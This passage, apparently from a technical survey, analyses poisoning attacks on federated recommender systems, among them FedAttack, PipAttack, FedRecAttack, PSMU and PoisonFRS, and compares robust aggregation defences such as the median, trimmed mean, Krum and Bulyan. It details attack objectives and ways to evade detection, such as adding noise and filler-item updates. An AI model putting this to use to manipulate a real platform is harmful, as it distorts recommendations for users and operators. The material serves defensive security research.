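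With the median, training failed at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. It also stalled at ε = 0, when the false workers sent only zeros, but withstood ε = −10, when they pushed hard in the correct direction. Krum failed at small values of ε and at 1, but withstood 10. By the formula for the mean, a plain average would have kept 0.52 of the honest gradient with 11 false workers at ε = 0.1. Krum was probably worse than no defence against this attack, although Xie and colleagues did not test a plain average against it.

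Their results are consistent with the earlier proofs. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* requires a positive inner product in its definition of resilience, but its proof that Krum meets this definition applies only when the true gradient is long compared with the variation among honest workers. With 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, the preprint's formula requires the true gradient to be about 59 times as long as the typical error of one honest worker. As training converges and the true gradient shrinks towards zero, no system with noisy gradients can keep meeting that length condition.

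The theorem on the median has a similar form. With 12 Byzantine workers out of 25, suitable false updates are certain to make the result point in the wrong direction on average if every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than 0.29 standard deviations of the honest values. The theorem on Krum is less informative about the experiment because at ε = 0.1 it requires more than 884 honest workers, whereas the attack succeeded with 14. This fits Xie and colleagues' remark that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

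They also explain why earlier tests missed these failures. Blanchard and colleagues used long reversed vectors, which Krum handles well. The original test of the median for distributed training used false labels, changing each digit to 9 minus that digit. This probably scattered the false gradients on both sides of the honest ones, while an effective attack puts them all on one side.

These experiments show that a rule can fail, but they do not show how many clients an attacker would need against a recommender. Between 44% and 48% of the workers were Byzantine, and the Byzantine workers knew every honest gradient. All workers drew their data from the same distribution. An ordinary malicious client sees only its own gradient and would have to estimate the others.

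Notation also varies between papers, which matters when reusing published settings. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes the same attack as (1 − ζ) times the gradient, with ζ = 1.1, so the Byzantine workers send −0.1 times the gradient, not −1.1 times.

### Which items rise and fall

A reversing client sends +w·u for its chosen item and −w·u for the unchosen one, the opposite of an honest BPR gradient. In the three-client round above, A's score under client 3's original embedding, (1, 1), falls from 1 to 0.93 and B's rises from 1 to 1.11.

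Unlike an honest client's gradient, which shrinks as the model learns, a reversing client's gradient grows as the attack succeeds, because w approaches 1 when the chosen item scores far below the unchosen one. The opposing gradients from honest clients with the same preferences also grow, so the outcome depends on how many such clients there are and on s.

Reversing the gradient pushes the model in the same direction as swapping the labels, but with a different strength. If a client claims to prefer the unchosen item and computes its gradient normally, its vectors have weight 1 − w instead of w. When the model scores the chosen item 2 points higher, a client that reverses its gradient sends 0.12·u and one that swaps the labels sends 0.88·u, about seven times as much. False labels can therefore do more immediate damage to a well-trained model than unscaled reversal. As the model learns the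 false preference, the effect of swapped labels fades and that of reversal increases.

With ordinary data, neither method promotes a particular item, because the chosen and unchosen items differ from client to client. In the Steam data, an average client samples about 31 unchosen games from more than 5,000, so any one reversing client has about a 0.6% chance of pushing up a given unpopular game in a round. A hit game that many users own would be pushed far more often, always downwards. The attack therefore tends to slow the rise of popular items and spread small gains across the rest of the catalogue.

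An attacker could use gradient reversal to promote a specific item by inventing the clients' data. If every malicious client lists the same item as unchosen in all its pairs, the reversed gradients all raise that item's score. Because the invented data is what makes this attack targeted, a test of plain gradient reversal should use each client's normal data.

### FedAttack and the choice of hard samples

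Wu and colleagues present FedAttack as the first untargeted attack on federated recommendation, although Chen and colleagues had tested gradient reversal two years earlier in a paper on defence. In FedAttack, a malicious client with K chosen items in its history labels the K items closest to its user embedding as unchosen and the K most distant as chosen. It then pairs the two groups at random and trains as usual.

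Recommender systems often train on hard negatives, which are items the user has not chosen but the model scores highly, because they teach the model finer distinctions. Many of the hardest negatives are items the user would like but has not yet seen. Treating them as disliked makes the model worse, and FedAttack does this deliberately.

The attack needs less knowledge than Xie and colleagues' because the client never sees other clients' gradients and need not know the aggregation rule. It does need a normal user's history, which Wu and colleagues assume comes from a hacked real account, and a large list of items. In their tests, a random 60% of the catalogue was enough for a satisfactory attack.

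They tested it on MovieLens films (6,040 users) and Amazon beauty products (40,226 users) with two recommenders. NCF uses a neural network to score each pair of user and item, and BERT4Rec predicts the next item from the sequence of earlier ones. The table shows benign clients' accuracy, measured by HR@5, when 5% of clients are malicious. The "best rival" is the most damaging of five other attacks.

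| Recommender and data | No attack | Swapped labels | Best rival | FedAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, films | 1.35% | 1.30% | 1.20% | 1.09% |
| NCF, beauty | 1.25% | 1.19% | 1.10% | 0.98% |
| BERT4Rec, films | 5.50% | 5.33% | 5.01% | 4.59% |
| BERT4Rec, beauty | 1.59% | 1.49% | 1.39% | 1.22% |

FedAttack lowered accuracy by 17% to 23% of its original value, and by 7% to 14% when only 1% of clients were malicious. In each row, it did more damage with less information than the best rival attack, which started from the average of the benign gradients. A real client does not receive that average. With 1% of clients malicious, swapping labels slightly raised NCF's accuracy.

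These percentages are low to begin with. On the film data with NCF, a fall from 1.35% to 1.09% means about 15 fewer users out of 5,700 had the withheld film in their top five. With BERT4Rec, the figure is about 52. Wu and colleagues averaged five runs and report that the differences from the other attacks are statistically significant. But those five other attacks did not include plain gradient reversal, so the experiment does not show that FedAttack is stronger than reversal at a well-chosen s.

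FedAttack probably does more damage than swapped labels because of the items it chooses. Swapped labels raise random items that few users would have seen anyway, while FedAttack pushes down the items at the top of the client's list, which are likely to rank high for similar users too. Longer gradients can hardly explain the difference, since under BPR swapping already gives a weight of 0.88 at a gap of 2, and the maximum is 1. Both recommenders in the test also have shared network weights, which the false samples distort as well.

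FedAttack's gradients are hard to spot by size because they come from an ordinary loss. On the film data, a limit on gradient length fully stopped the five other attacks but not FedAttack. Wu and colleagues also plotted the clients' gradients at several stages of training and found many outliers, most of which came from benign clients. A server that drops every unusual update would therefore exclude many benign clients, whose recommendations could get worse.

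## Aiming the ascent at one item

An attacker promoting one item would ideally maximize its exposure rate by gradient ascent. But a small shift in the item's embedding doesn't change this rate until the item displaces another from some user's top K, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers instead maximize a smooth substitute, called the promotion objective. The attacks differ mainly in which substitute they use and whose preferences they compute it for.

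### One attack in two notations

If the promotion objective is the target item's score for one user, u · v_t, its gradient with respect to the item's embedding v_t is u. A malicious client therefore sends −u to increase the score.

Most papers instead define a loss for the attacker, such as −u · v_t, and have the malicious client send its gradient as usual. That gradient is also −u. Ascent on the promotion objective and descent on the attacker's loss are the same attack, so a paper may describe gradient ascent even if its malicious clients "minimise" something. In some systems, including the one Yin and colleagues attack, the server adds the updates that clients send, which changes the sign again. An attacker who wants to demote an item reverses the objective. In the PipAttack paper, Zhang and colleagues note that demotion works analogously, but they test only promotion.

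### Reversing BPR with the target as the unchosen item

Malicious clients can promote an item by listing it as unchosen in invented data and reversing the gradient. How strongly this promotes the item can be derived from the BPR formula, though none of the attacks described below uses this method.

Suppose a fake user with embedding u claims to have chosen a rival item r over the target t. Let d = u · v_r − u · v_t, the rival's score minus the target's. The BPR gradient for the target is (1 − σ(d))·u, so a client that reverses its gradients sends −(1 − σ(d))·u, which raises the target's score.

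If the fake user instead swaps the pair and descends honestly, the client sends −σ(d)·u. The table compares the two weights:

| d | Target's position | Ascent: 1 − σ(d) | Swapped pair: σ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Trails by 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Trails by 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | Level | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | Leads by 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| −4 | Leads by 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The push from gradient ascent does not fade once the target leads, and this changes the target's final position. Suppose that in every round m malicious and h honest clients, all with embedding u, compare the target with the same rival, and the honest users prefer the rival. Each honest client pushes the target down with weight 1 − σ(d), where d is the rival's score minus the target's. If the malicious clients swap the pair, so that the target is treated as the preferred item, the upward and downward pushes balance when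 m·σ(d) = h·(1 − σ(d)), which gives the target a lead of ln(m/h). With 30 malicious and 10 honest clients, the target settles 1.1 ahead, and with the numbers reversed it settles 1.1 behind. If the malicious clients use ascent instead, each pushes the target up with the same weight as an honest client pushes it down, so the target climbs without limit if m is larger than h and sinks without limit if m is smaller.

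A tester who tries only false interactions may see the target item level off and conclude that the system limits the damage, when the limit comes only from the BPR loss.

### Honest clients dilute the push

How many honest clients oppose the attacker depends on the item. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, calculate the share of an item's gradients that comes from malicious clients. If p is the malicious fraction and q is the probability that an honest client has the item in its training data, the expected share is

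p / ((1 − p)·q + p).

The formula assumes that every selected malicious client sends a gradient for the target. For an item that hardly anyone has chosen, q is roughly the chance that an honest client draws it as a random unchosen item. On Steam, this is the figure of about 0.6% calculated earlier. In MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings, the average client has rated 166 films and q is about 4.7%. An attacker who controls 0.6% of clients on Steam, or 4.5% on MovieLens-1M, therefore sends as many gradients for such an item as the honest clients do. In their FedRecAttack experiments, Rong and colleagues likewise found that attacks were more effective on sparser data.

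Opposition also grows as the attack succeeds, because an honest client pushes an unchosen item down harder the higher it ranks.

### The attacker cannot see the users

The second obstacle is choosing which direction to move the item's embedding. In the earlier example, the three clients had embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Moving an item along (1, 1) raises its score for all three. Moving it along (1, −1), the direction that would suit a lone user with that embedding, raises its score for client 1, lowers it for client 2 and leaves it unchanged for client 3. An attacker who knew all the embeddings could move the item along their sum, (2, 2).

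Each attack below uses a substitute for the missing embeddings. PipAttack uses outside information about which items are popular, and FedRecAttack uses interactions that users have made public. Three later attacks simulate users, and the last two infer popular items from the model the server sends out.

### PipAttack: dressing the target as a popular item

PipAttack begins with a minimum requirement, that the malicious clients themselves receive the target in their top K. Its explicit promotion loss is

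L_exp = −Σ ln r̂,

where r̂ is the predicted probability that a malicious client's user would choose the target, and the sum runs over the malicious clients. Lowering this loss has much the same effect as inserting false interactions with the target, so it should also raise the target for honest users who resemble the malicious ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, this part alone needs a fairly large number of malicious clients because honest updates dilute it.

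They therefore add a second loss that exploits popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to over-recommend popular items. In their trained model, the embeddings of similarly popular items formed clusters. The attacker labels items by popularity, using public clues such as Spotify's charts or eBay sales counts, and trains a small neural network to predict the label from the embedding. The attacker then freezes this network and moves the target's embedding until the network assigns it to the most popular class. Pulling the target towards one random popular item would be simpler, but would work well only if that item suited each user's taste.

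The third loss is the distance between each false gradient and the average of the gradients that the malicious clients would have sent honestly. It discourages uploads that look unusual or damage the model. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the three losses:

L = L_exp + α·L_pop + γ·L_dis.

The tests used NCF, the neural recommender that FedAttack also targeted, on MovieLens-1M and on phone product ratings from 13,174 Amazon customers. The target was the least popular item in each dataset. When 10% of clients were malicious on MovieLens and 5% on Amazon, the target was in every user's top five after the 40th epoch.

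The attacker in these tests had unusually good popularity information. The datasets contain no charts or sales counts, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the labels from the full interaction data and put the top 10% of items in the most popular class. Labels taken from another website would contain more errors, and the experiments do not show how many the attack can tolerate.

When 20% of clients were malicious, removing just explicit promotion made the attack much weaker. Removing just the popularity loss slowed the attack, but it still reached every user by the 17th epoch on MovieLens and the 14th on Amazon, well after the full version did.

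The rest of PipAttack seems to matter more when 10% of clients are malicious than when 20% are. When Rong and colleagues reran the attacks on MovieLens-1M, explicit promotion alone reached no users at 10%, while the full PipAttack reached 95% of them. At 20%, both reached every user.

To test the distance loss, Zhang and colleagues compared the distributions of gradient values from malicious and honest clients. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.005 with the distance loss and 0.177 without it. But they averaged the gradients within each group first, so this does not show that a single malicious upload would look like an honest one.

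Zhang and colleagues report that the poisoned recommender's accuracy remained competitive, but in Rong and colleagues' rerun, HR@10 fell by about a quarter, from 0.594 without an attack to 0.438 under PipAttack with 10% malicious clients. The attack may not be the whole cause, because HR@10 lay between 0.432 and 0.445 in all 16 runs of PipAttack and three other attacks, whether 10% or 40% of clients were malicious, and even in four runs in which the target item reached no users. Rong and colleagues took the settings for these attacks from the PipAttack paper, so a difference in set-up between the attacked and clean runs could explain much of the gap.

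### FedRecAttack: reconstructing users from public traces

On many platforms, purchases and viewing histories are private but likes, follows and comments are not. FedRecAttack uses these public interactions to estimate the missing user embeddings. The attacker holds the current item embeddings fixed and finds, for each user, the embedding that minimises the BPR loss on the public interactions alone. A real client fits its user embedding in much the same way, but with all its data.

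The attacker can now estimate each user's top K and compare the target with the last item in it. Let x be that item's score minus the target's. The attacker minimises the sum over users of

g(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and g(x) = eˣ − 1 if x < 0.

While the target is outside the list, the slope is 1, so the push is at full strength. Once the target is inside, the slope is eˣ, which falls to 0.14 when the target leads by 2 and to 0.02 when it leads by 4. Reversed BPR, by contrast, pushes hardest when the target is already far ahead. Rong and colleagues attribute their attack's small side effects to the weakening push, which leaves the target's score only slightly above that of the last recommended item. In their tests on MovieLens-1M, HR@10 fell only from 0.594 to 0.590 with 10% malicious clients.

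The attacker plans one round at a time because it does not know the honest clients' future gradients. Each round, it computes one gradient per item and divides it among the malicious clients the server has selected. Each client can send gradients for at most 60 items, and each gradient can have a length of at most 1. Every selected malicious client sends the target item's gradient and gradients for other items, which are drawn at random with a preference for items with long gradients.

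Rong and colleagues argue that a server cannot easily recognise such uploads, because honest gradients vary widely and carry noise. But all the malicious gradients for the target in a round are fractions of the same vector, so they point in exactly the same direction unless the attacker adds noise too. Honest clients' gradients for an item differ in direction because each depends on the client's own user embedding.

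The results depend sharply on the malicious fraction. On MovieLens-100K, a smaller set with 943 users, the exposure rates were:

| Malicious fraction | ER@5 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 |
| 2% | 0.004 |
| 3% | 0.690 |
| 5% | 0.940 |
| 10% | 0.948 |

At 3%, the attack reached an ER@5 of 0.97 on MovieLens-1M and 0.98 on Steam, although the system would have looked safe in a test that stopped at 2%. Limiting the number of items each client could touch had little effect, as exposure stayed between 0.94 and 0.95 whether the limit was 20 or 100.

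Exposure was zero on all three datasets when no interactions were public, but at least 0.94 when only 1% were. Users in MovieLens-100K have 106 interactions on average, so 1% is about one film per person. One film reveals little about a person's taste, which suggests that the attack needs only rough information about the user population.

In the experiment, however, a random sample of every user's history was public. Real likes and comments come disproportionately from a minority of users, and many users leave none. It is unclear whether 1% would be enough in that case.

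In the same experiments, the effectiveness of false data varied by dataset. On MovieLens-1M, fake users who ran the standard software on invented histories barely promoted the target. The best such attack reached 4% of users with 5% malicious clients and 14% with 10%. On the sparser Steam data, fake users who claimed to own the target and the most popular games reached 72% of users with 5% malicious clients. An operator with a large catalogue and short user histories therefore cannot rely on checking gradients alone.

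### Random and hard simulated users

Critics of FedRecAttack consider its reliance on public interactions unrealistic. *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (Rong, He and Chen, 2022) presents two attacks that need no public interactions, only the information a selected client receives.

In the first attack, A-ra, the attacker draws simulated user embeddings from a normal distribution centred on zero. The attacker's loss is the average of −ln r̂ over these users, where r̂ is the predicted probability that a simulated user would choose the target. Each malicious client sends the gradient of this loss with respect to all shared parameters, including the neural network's weights and the item embeddings.

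The attack depends on changing the network weights. In a dot-product model, each simulated user pushes the target item in the direction of that user's embedding. When the simulated users are spread evenly around zero, these pushes largely cancel. In a neural model, the attacker can also change how the network combines users with items, until almost any user embedding gives the target a high score. Rong, He and Chen claim their attacks work only where the scoring function is a trained network, and the paper on popular item embeddings also lists them as inapplicable to matrix factorisation.

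The second attack, A-hum, simulates what Rong, He and Chen call "hard" users. A user is hard if their client has sampled the target as an unchosen item, because the client's honest gradients then lower the target's score. The attacker starts with random user embeddings as before, but then changes them by gradient descent so that the model predicts a low score for the target. Promoting the target to these simulated users counters the honest gradients that lower its score most.

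The tests used a small NCF model with eight-dimensional embeddings on MovieLens-1M and on Amazon's digital music data (16,566 users and 11,797 products). The target was again the least popular item. With 0.5% malicious clients on MovieLens (about 30) and 0.1% on Amazon (about 17), both attacks raised the target's exposure to nearly 1 within a few epochs. Explicit promotion, the part of PipAttack that needs no popularity data, had only a slight and unstable effect under the same conditions.

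On MovieLens, neither attack weakened until the malicious fraction dropped to 0.1%. Rong, He and Chen give a single set of figures for a comparison at 0.1% and 0.2%. Under A-ra, ER@5 peaked at 0.45 and ended at 0.23. Under A-hum, it rose more slowly but peaked at 1 and ended at 0.57. The A-hum model that users would receive at the end of training showed the target to little more than half of them, so the peak alone overstates the attack's success. Rong, He and Chen measured only exposure, not the effect on accuracy.

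### PSMU: users with invented histories

Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems*, object that random vectors represent users poorly. In their PSMU attack, a malicious client picks 30 random items, treats them as its history and trains a user embedding on them while keeping the item embeddings fixed. It creates a new history each time it takes part, so a few clients can simulate many users.

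The synthetic users' random histories resemble no real person's, so Yuan and colleagues checked whether these users still receive similar recommendations to real users. They compared the ten items recommended most often to each group. The two lists shared nine items on MovieLens-1M and all ten on Amazon digital music, giving Jaccard similarities (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both lists) of 0.82 and 1.0.

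This result supports the method, but it also reflects the recommenders tested. On the Amazon data, HR@20 stayed below about 0.02 in the paper's plots, even without an attack. A model that recommends much the same popular items to everyone is easy to attack, because an item that gets onto the common list reaches almost every user. The result may not hold for a system with more personalized recommendations.

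The attacker then minimises

Σ σ(r̂_j − r̂_t),

where r̂_t is the target's predicted score and j runs over the target's rivals for each synthetic user. The rivals are the user's top-ranked items and also some "alternative products", items whose embeddings resemble the target's and whose scores are relatively high. Beating these similar items gives the target a better chance with users who would otherwise receive one of them. Without the alternatives, the attack took longer to reach everyone.

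To limit side effects, a PSMU client sends item gradients only for the target, together with gradients for the network weights. A normal client sends gradients for dozens of items, so a server could identify a PSMU client with one target by counting the items in each upload, unless the attacker added gradients for other items to disguise the upload.

Yuan and colleagues tested NCF and LightGCN, which also uses the graph of links between users and items. With 0.1% of clients malicious (six on MovieLens and sixteen on Amazon), the target reached every user within three epochs in all four combinations of model and data. A-hum reached every user in three of the four, but more slowly, and only about 23% of users with NCF on MovieLens. On MovieLens, as few as three malicious clients could expose every user to the target with NCF, and as few as two with LightGCN. At the 0.1% level, all the attacks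 had little effect on accuracy. In Yin and colleagues' tests on other data, however, PSMU, which uses synthetic users, reached nobody.

### PoisonFRS: a fixed destination instead of a gradient

PoisonFRS, by Yin and colleagues, does not model real users at all. The attacker chooses a destination for the target item's embedding in advance, and each fake user sends the difference between that destination and the current embedding. Because the attacker trains no model and differentiates no loss, PoisonFRS is not strictly gradient ascent, unlike the other attacks in this section. However, the vector is the same as a descent step on half the squared distance to the destination, so the server cannot tell from the upload whether the sender computed a gradient.

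To choose the destination, the attacker first guesses which items are popular. Yin and colleagues reason that because most items are unpopular, the average of all item embeddings resembles an unpopular item, and popular items should differ from it most. The attacker takes the dot product of each embedding with this average, picks the few items with the lowest dot products, averages their embeddings and multiplies the result by a factor λ.

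Without the factor λ, an average of popular embeddings would make the target only about as attractive as those items. In a dot-product model, multiplying the target's embedding by λ multiplies every user's score for the target by λ. On data from the review site Yelp, exposure was low at λ = 1, rose with λ and levelled off at about λ = 10.

The signs of the scores explain why exposure levels off. A larger λ moves the target above every other item for users whose score for the destination is positive, but further down for users whose score is negative. Exposure therefore cannot rise much beyond the share of users with a positive score. The Yelp figures fit this explanation. With 0.05% fake users, the target appeared in the top five for 73% of users and in the top 50 for 74%, so almost everyone without it in their top five also lacked it in their top 50.

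A high λ can also make the target's embedding unusually long. At λ = 10, it can be up to ten times as long as the embeddings of the popular items from which the attacker built it. An operator who checked the lengths of the item embeddings might notice this without examining any client's upload.

Fake users also send updates for 59 filler items, chosen from those that have moved furthest since the attack began. These updates are meant to hold the items at their earlier positions, so that honest training does not lift them above the target, and to make the upload look normal. On Yelp, the number of filler items hardly affected exposure, even when it was zero, so they seem to be useful there mainly for concealment. One fake user touched 83 different items over the whole attack, while genuine users averaged 76.

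Two fake users in the same round would send identical updates for the target, which a server could easily detect. Yin and colleagues added random noise to each update, and the target lost almost no exposure. They also plotted genuine and fake updates in two dimensions and found them mixed together, but such a plot discards much of the information that a trained detector could use.

The tests used Steam, Yelp and two MovieLens sets with 10 and 20 million ratings, again with the least popular item as the target. With plain averaging and 0.03% fake users, the target reached 72% of users on Yelp and at least 98% on the other three. Steam has 3,753 users, so 0.03% is about one account. The attack began at round 50 of 300 by default, but on Yelp it worked better when it began at round 150 or 200, when the embeddings contained more information about popularity. Operators therefore need to keep watching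 for attacks even if early training passes without incident.

### PIECK: popular items as stand-ins for people

PIECK, the attack in the 2025 paper on popular item embeddings, identifies popular items by how much their embeddings change. Many clients train a popular item in each round, so its embedding changes more, and for longer, than that of an item few people have chosen. A malicious client measures how far each embedding has moved since the client last took part, adds up two such measurements and selects the items with the highest totals. On MovieLens-100K, the 50 items whose embeddings changed fastest included some unpopular ones in the first few rounds, but few after 20 rounds.

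Zhang and colleagues use the selected items in two versions of the attack. The first, PIECK-IPE, raises the cosine similarity between the target and the popular items, giving more weight to more popular items. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two embeddings, not their lengths. The attacker treats items on the target's side of the embedding space separately from those on the opposite side, so that the larger group does not determine the direction alone.

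A small step along the gradient of a cosine turns a vector without lengthening it, so this version should not produce the oversized embedding that PoisonFRS does. A check on embedding length would probably miss the attack. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the target's exposure may decline as training goes on, because recommendations become more personal and even popular items no longer suit everyone.

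The second version, PIECK-UEA, minimises the average of −ln r̂, as A-ra does, but computes r̂ using the embeddings of popular items in place of user embeddings. This can work because the model handles users and items symmetrically and trains popular items together with most of the users. On MovieLens-100K, 98% of users had interacted with at least one of the ten items the method selected, and the distributions of popular-item and user embeddings were similar.

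In a dot-product model, each popular item then moves the target's embedding in the direction of its own, so the target moves along a weighted sum of popular embeddings. PoisonFRS moves the target in nearly the same direction by simply averaging popular embeddings. Both attacks also avoid the cancellation that makes A-ra fail in such models, because popular items' embeddings tend to point towards those of users instead of spreading evenly around zero.

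Zhang and colleagues tested PIECK on matrix factorisation and neural recommenders with three datasets. They report that PIECK-UEA can be more effective and that PIECK-IPE needs less computation. In either version, the server must select the same malicious client at least three times before that client can attack, because it needs three copies of the model to measure movement twice. Anonymous, short-lived clients would make this harder for an attacker, but they would also leave the server without a history to use in detecting malicious clients.

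### Selected users and ordered histories

An attacker may want to reach only some users, such as the supporters of one party. In 2025, Yan and colleagues published an attack on chosen subgroups. In the three-client example, moving an item along (1, −1) would promote it to client 1 and hide it from client 2. The overall exposure rate is a poor way to detect this kind of attack. If the attacker reaches every member of a group that makes up 5% of users and nobody else, the overall rate is only 0.05. A tester should also calculate exposure for each group of similar users.

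*DARTS* is another targeted attack, aimed at sequential recommenders such as BERT4Rec. Many of these models compute a user's embedding from the embeddings of the items in their history. A false update to one item can therefore change the representation of every user whose history includes it, as well as the item's own score.

### How many accounts an attack needs

The share of malicious clients in the headline results fell from 10% to 0.03% in about two years. The table shows one of the strongest results for each attack. Except for PSMU, the client counts are approximations calculated from the percentages.

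| Attack | Recommender and data | Malicious clients | ER@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | NCF, MovieLens-1M | 10% (600) | 1.00 |
| FedRecAttack | Matrix factorisation, MovieLens-1M | 3% (180) | 0.97 |
| A-hum | NCF, MovieLens-1M | 0.5% (30) | Near 1 |
| PSMU | NCF, MovieLens-1M | 0.05% (3) | 1.00 |
| PoisonFRS | Dot product, Steam | 0.03% (1) | 0.98 |

Better promotion objectives explain only part of this fall, because the servers also combined updates differently. In the PipAttack tests, the server divided the sum of the gradients by the number of selected clients, about 600 per round on MovieLens. In the FedRecAttack, A-hum and PSMU tests, it took the sum without dividing. In the PoisonFRS tests, it averaged each item's updates over only the clients that had sent one for that item. If one malicious client sends a vector of length 1 for an item that no other client has updated, the combined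 vector has length about 1/600 under the first rule and 1 under the other two.

In PoisonFRS, each genuine client multiplies its gradient by the learning rate, 0.05, before sending it, and the server adds the result unchanged. A fake user skips the multiplication and sends the full difference between the target item's current embedding and the value the attacker wants. If no other client updates the item in that round, its embedding reaches that value in one step.

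The number of accounts also does little to limit the attacker when the server accepts vectors of any length. Of the attacks in the table, only FedRecAttack is designed with a fixed limit on gradient length. PipAttack merely penalises unusual gradients. Before estimating how many accounts an attacker would need, a tester therefore needs to state how the server combines updates and the maximum vector length it accepts.

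## Choosing an aggregation rule: why robust averages fail on rarely rated items

A single malicious client can change a plain average to any vector it chooses. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a calculation that a few extreme updates barely affect.

The usual measure of a rule's strength is its breakdown point, the fraction of false updates above which an attacker can make the rule return an arbitrary result. The mean's breakdown point is zero. No rule that treats all updates alike can have a breakdown point above one half, because beyond that the false updates are the majority. Researchers derived these figures for systems where every worker updates every parameter, so they do not apply directly to sparse aggregation.

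### Four rules on one set of updates

Suppose five honest clients send these gradients for one item: (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.6), (1.2, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Their mean is (0.8, 0.4). Two malicious clients also compute (0.8, 0.4), but each reverses its sign, multiplies it by 5 and sends (−4, −2).

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the five honest updates | (0.80, 0.40) |
| Mean of all seven | (−0.57, −0.29) |
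| Coordinate-wise median | (0.60, 0.20) |
| Trimmed mean, two values off each end | (0.60, 0.27) |
| Mean after clipping to length 1 | (0.28, 0.15) |
| Krum, allowing for two false updates | (1.00, 0.20) |

The plain mean points the wrong way, and all four robust rules keep the right direction.

To compute the **median**, the server sorts the seven values of each coordinate and takes the middle one. The two false updates lower the result from (0.80, 0.40), the median of the honest updates, to (0.60, 0.20). The median has a breakdown point of one half, and the server does not need to know how many clients are malicious.

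*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018; not the PoisonFRS group) proved error bounds for the median and the trimmed mean. When 5% of the machines in its handwritten-digit test trained on false labels, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the mean but was 87.2% with the median.

The proof for the median assumes that the gradients have bounded variance and are not too skewed. When gradients are skewed, the median can differ from the mean even if every client is honest. If five clients send 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for a coordinate, the mean is 0.2 and the median is 0. BPR gradients are largest for the users the model serves worst, so the median may discard those users' gradients.

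**Trimmed mean.** For each coordinate, the server removes the largest and smallest fraction β of the values and averages the rest. The breakdown point is β, so the operator must set β at least as high as the malicious fraction, but setting it higher than necessary can reduce accuracy. The proof also needs a stricter assumption than the median's, one that excludes heavy-tailed gradients.

In exchange, the trimmed mean has a better error bound when each client holds little data. With n data points on each of N machines and a malicious fraction α, the two bounds are, up to constants and logarithms:

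trimmed mean: α/√n + 1/√(nN)

median: α/√n + 1/√(nN) + 1/n

The extra term is harmless when n is at least about as large as N, but in recommenders n is usually much smaller. On Steam, n is about 31 interactions per user and N is 3,753 users, so 1/n is 0.03 and 1/√(nN) is 0.003. Yin and colleagues also proved that, for strongly convex losses, no algorithm can beat the trimmed mean's bound by more than such factors, but the matrix factorisation loss is not strongly convex.

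With **norm clipping**, the server multiplies each update g by min(1, S/|g|), which shortens any update longer than S to length S, and then takes the mean. The mean can't be longer than S, however large the attacker's updates are, but enough clipped updates can still reverse it. In the example, three more clients sending (−4, −2) would do so. Clipping to length 1 also slightly shortens two of the honest updates.

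Clipping relies only on honest updates having a typical length. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reports that clipping considerably limited known backdoor attacks, which train a model to misbehave on inputs the attacker picks. The paper also warns that an attacker could design the most damaging update that fits within the limit, or spread the attack over several rounds. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that limits low enough to stop its attack, combined with strong added noise, greatly reduced accuracy on the model's main task.

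Krum scores each update using its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number that may be false. Here, that means three neighbours. The update (1.0, 0.2) scores 0.44, and each false update scores 52.12.

Leaving out the distant updates is essential. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* shows that a rule using the distances to all updates fails against two cooperating attackers. One sends a remote vector that drags the average of all updates away from the honest ones. The other sends that average, which the rule selects because it has the smallest total squared distance to the updates.

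Krum needs n to exceed 2f + 2, so its breakdown point is just under one half. Its proof assumes that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, but clients in a recommender have different tastes. Krum also discards all updates but one. Zhang and colleagues left it out of the defence tests in the PipAttack paper because it severely reduces accuracy. Comparing gradients, as Krum does, also causes a problem when clients train with Adam.

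### Bulyan

Krum compares whole vectors, so a false update can hide a large error in one coordinate. *Cronus* (2019) describes an attack in which the false update equals the honest average everywhere except in a single coordinate, where it has a large value. If honest updates typically differ by 0.1 in each of 10,000 coordinates, the distance between two of them is 10, so the attacker can add an error of about 10 to one coordinate without standing out.

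El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed Bulyan to close this gap. It first filters whole updates and then filters each coordinate. *FedGraM* (2025) gives these steps:

1. Apply a robust rule such as Krum to the updates.
2. Move the update closest to its output into a selected set.
3. Repeat with the remaining updates until the set contains n − 2f of them.
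4. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* uses a version of Bulyan that selects two fewer updates, and states the condition n ≥ 4f + 3. The breakdown point is therefore just under one quarter. Bulyan needs eleven updates to handle two attackers, so the seven above are too few. With eleven, the steps above would select seven updates and average three values in each coordinate.

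El Mhamdi and colleagues report that Bulyan trained models as if all the gradients were honest, with a reasonable increase in batch size. A later version, multi-Bulyan, averages more of the updates. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) prove in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* that multi-Bulyan approaches the speed of plain averaging when almost all workers are honest.

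*Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024), however, found that Bulyan did not consistently outperform its two components, a multi-update form of Krum and the trimmed mean, because its first stage discards honest clients. Bulyan's benefit was in the worst case, when an attack completely evaded one component. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) points out that attacks built for Krum can also work against Bulyan.

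Bulyan's special advantage is probably small for item embeddings. The same differences of 0.1 across 32 coordinates give a distance of only 0.57, so a large error is hard to hide. Bulyan also needs more than three honest updates for each false one, which is a serious handicap when few clients update an item.

### When most clients send nothing

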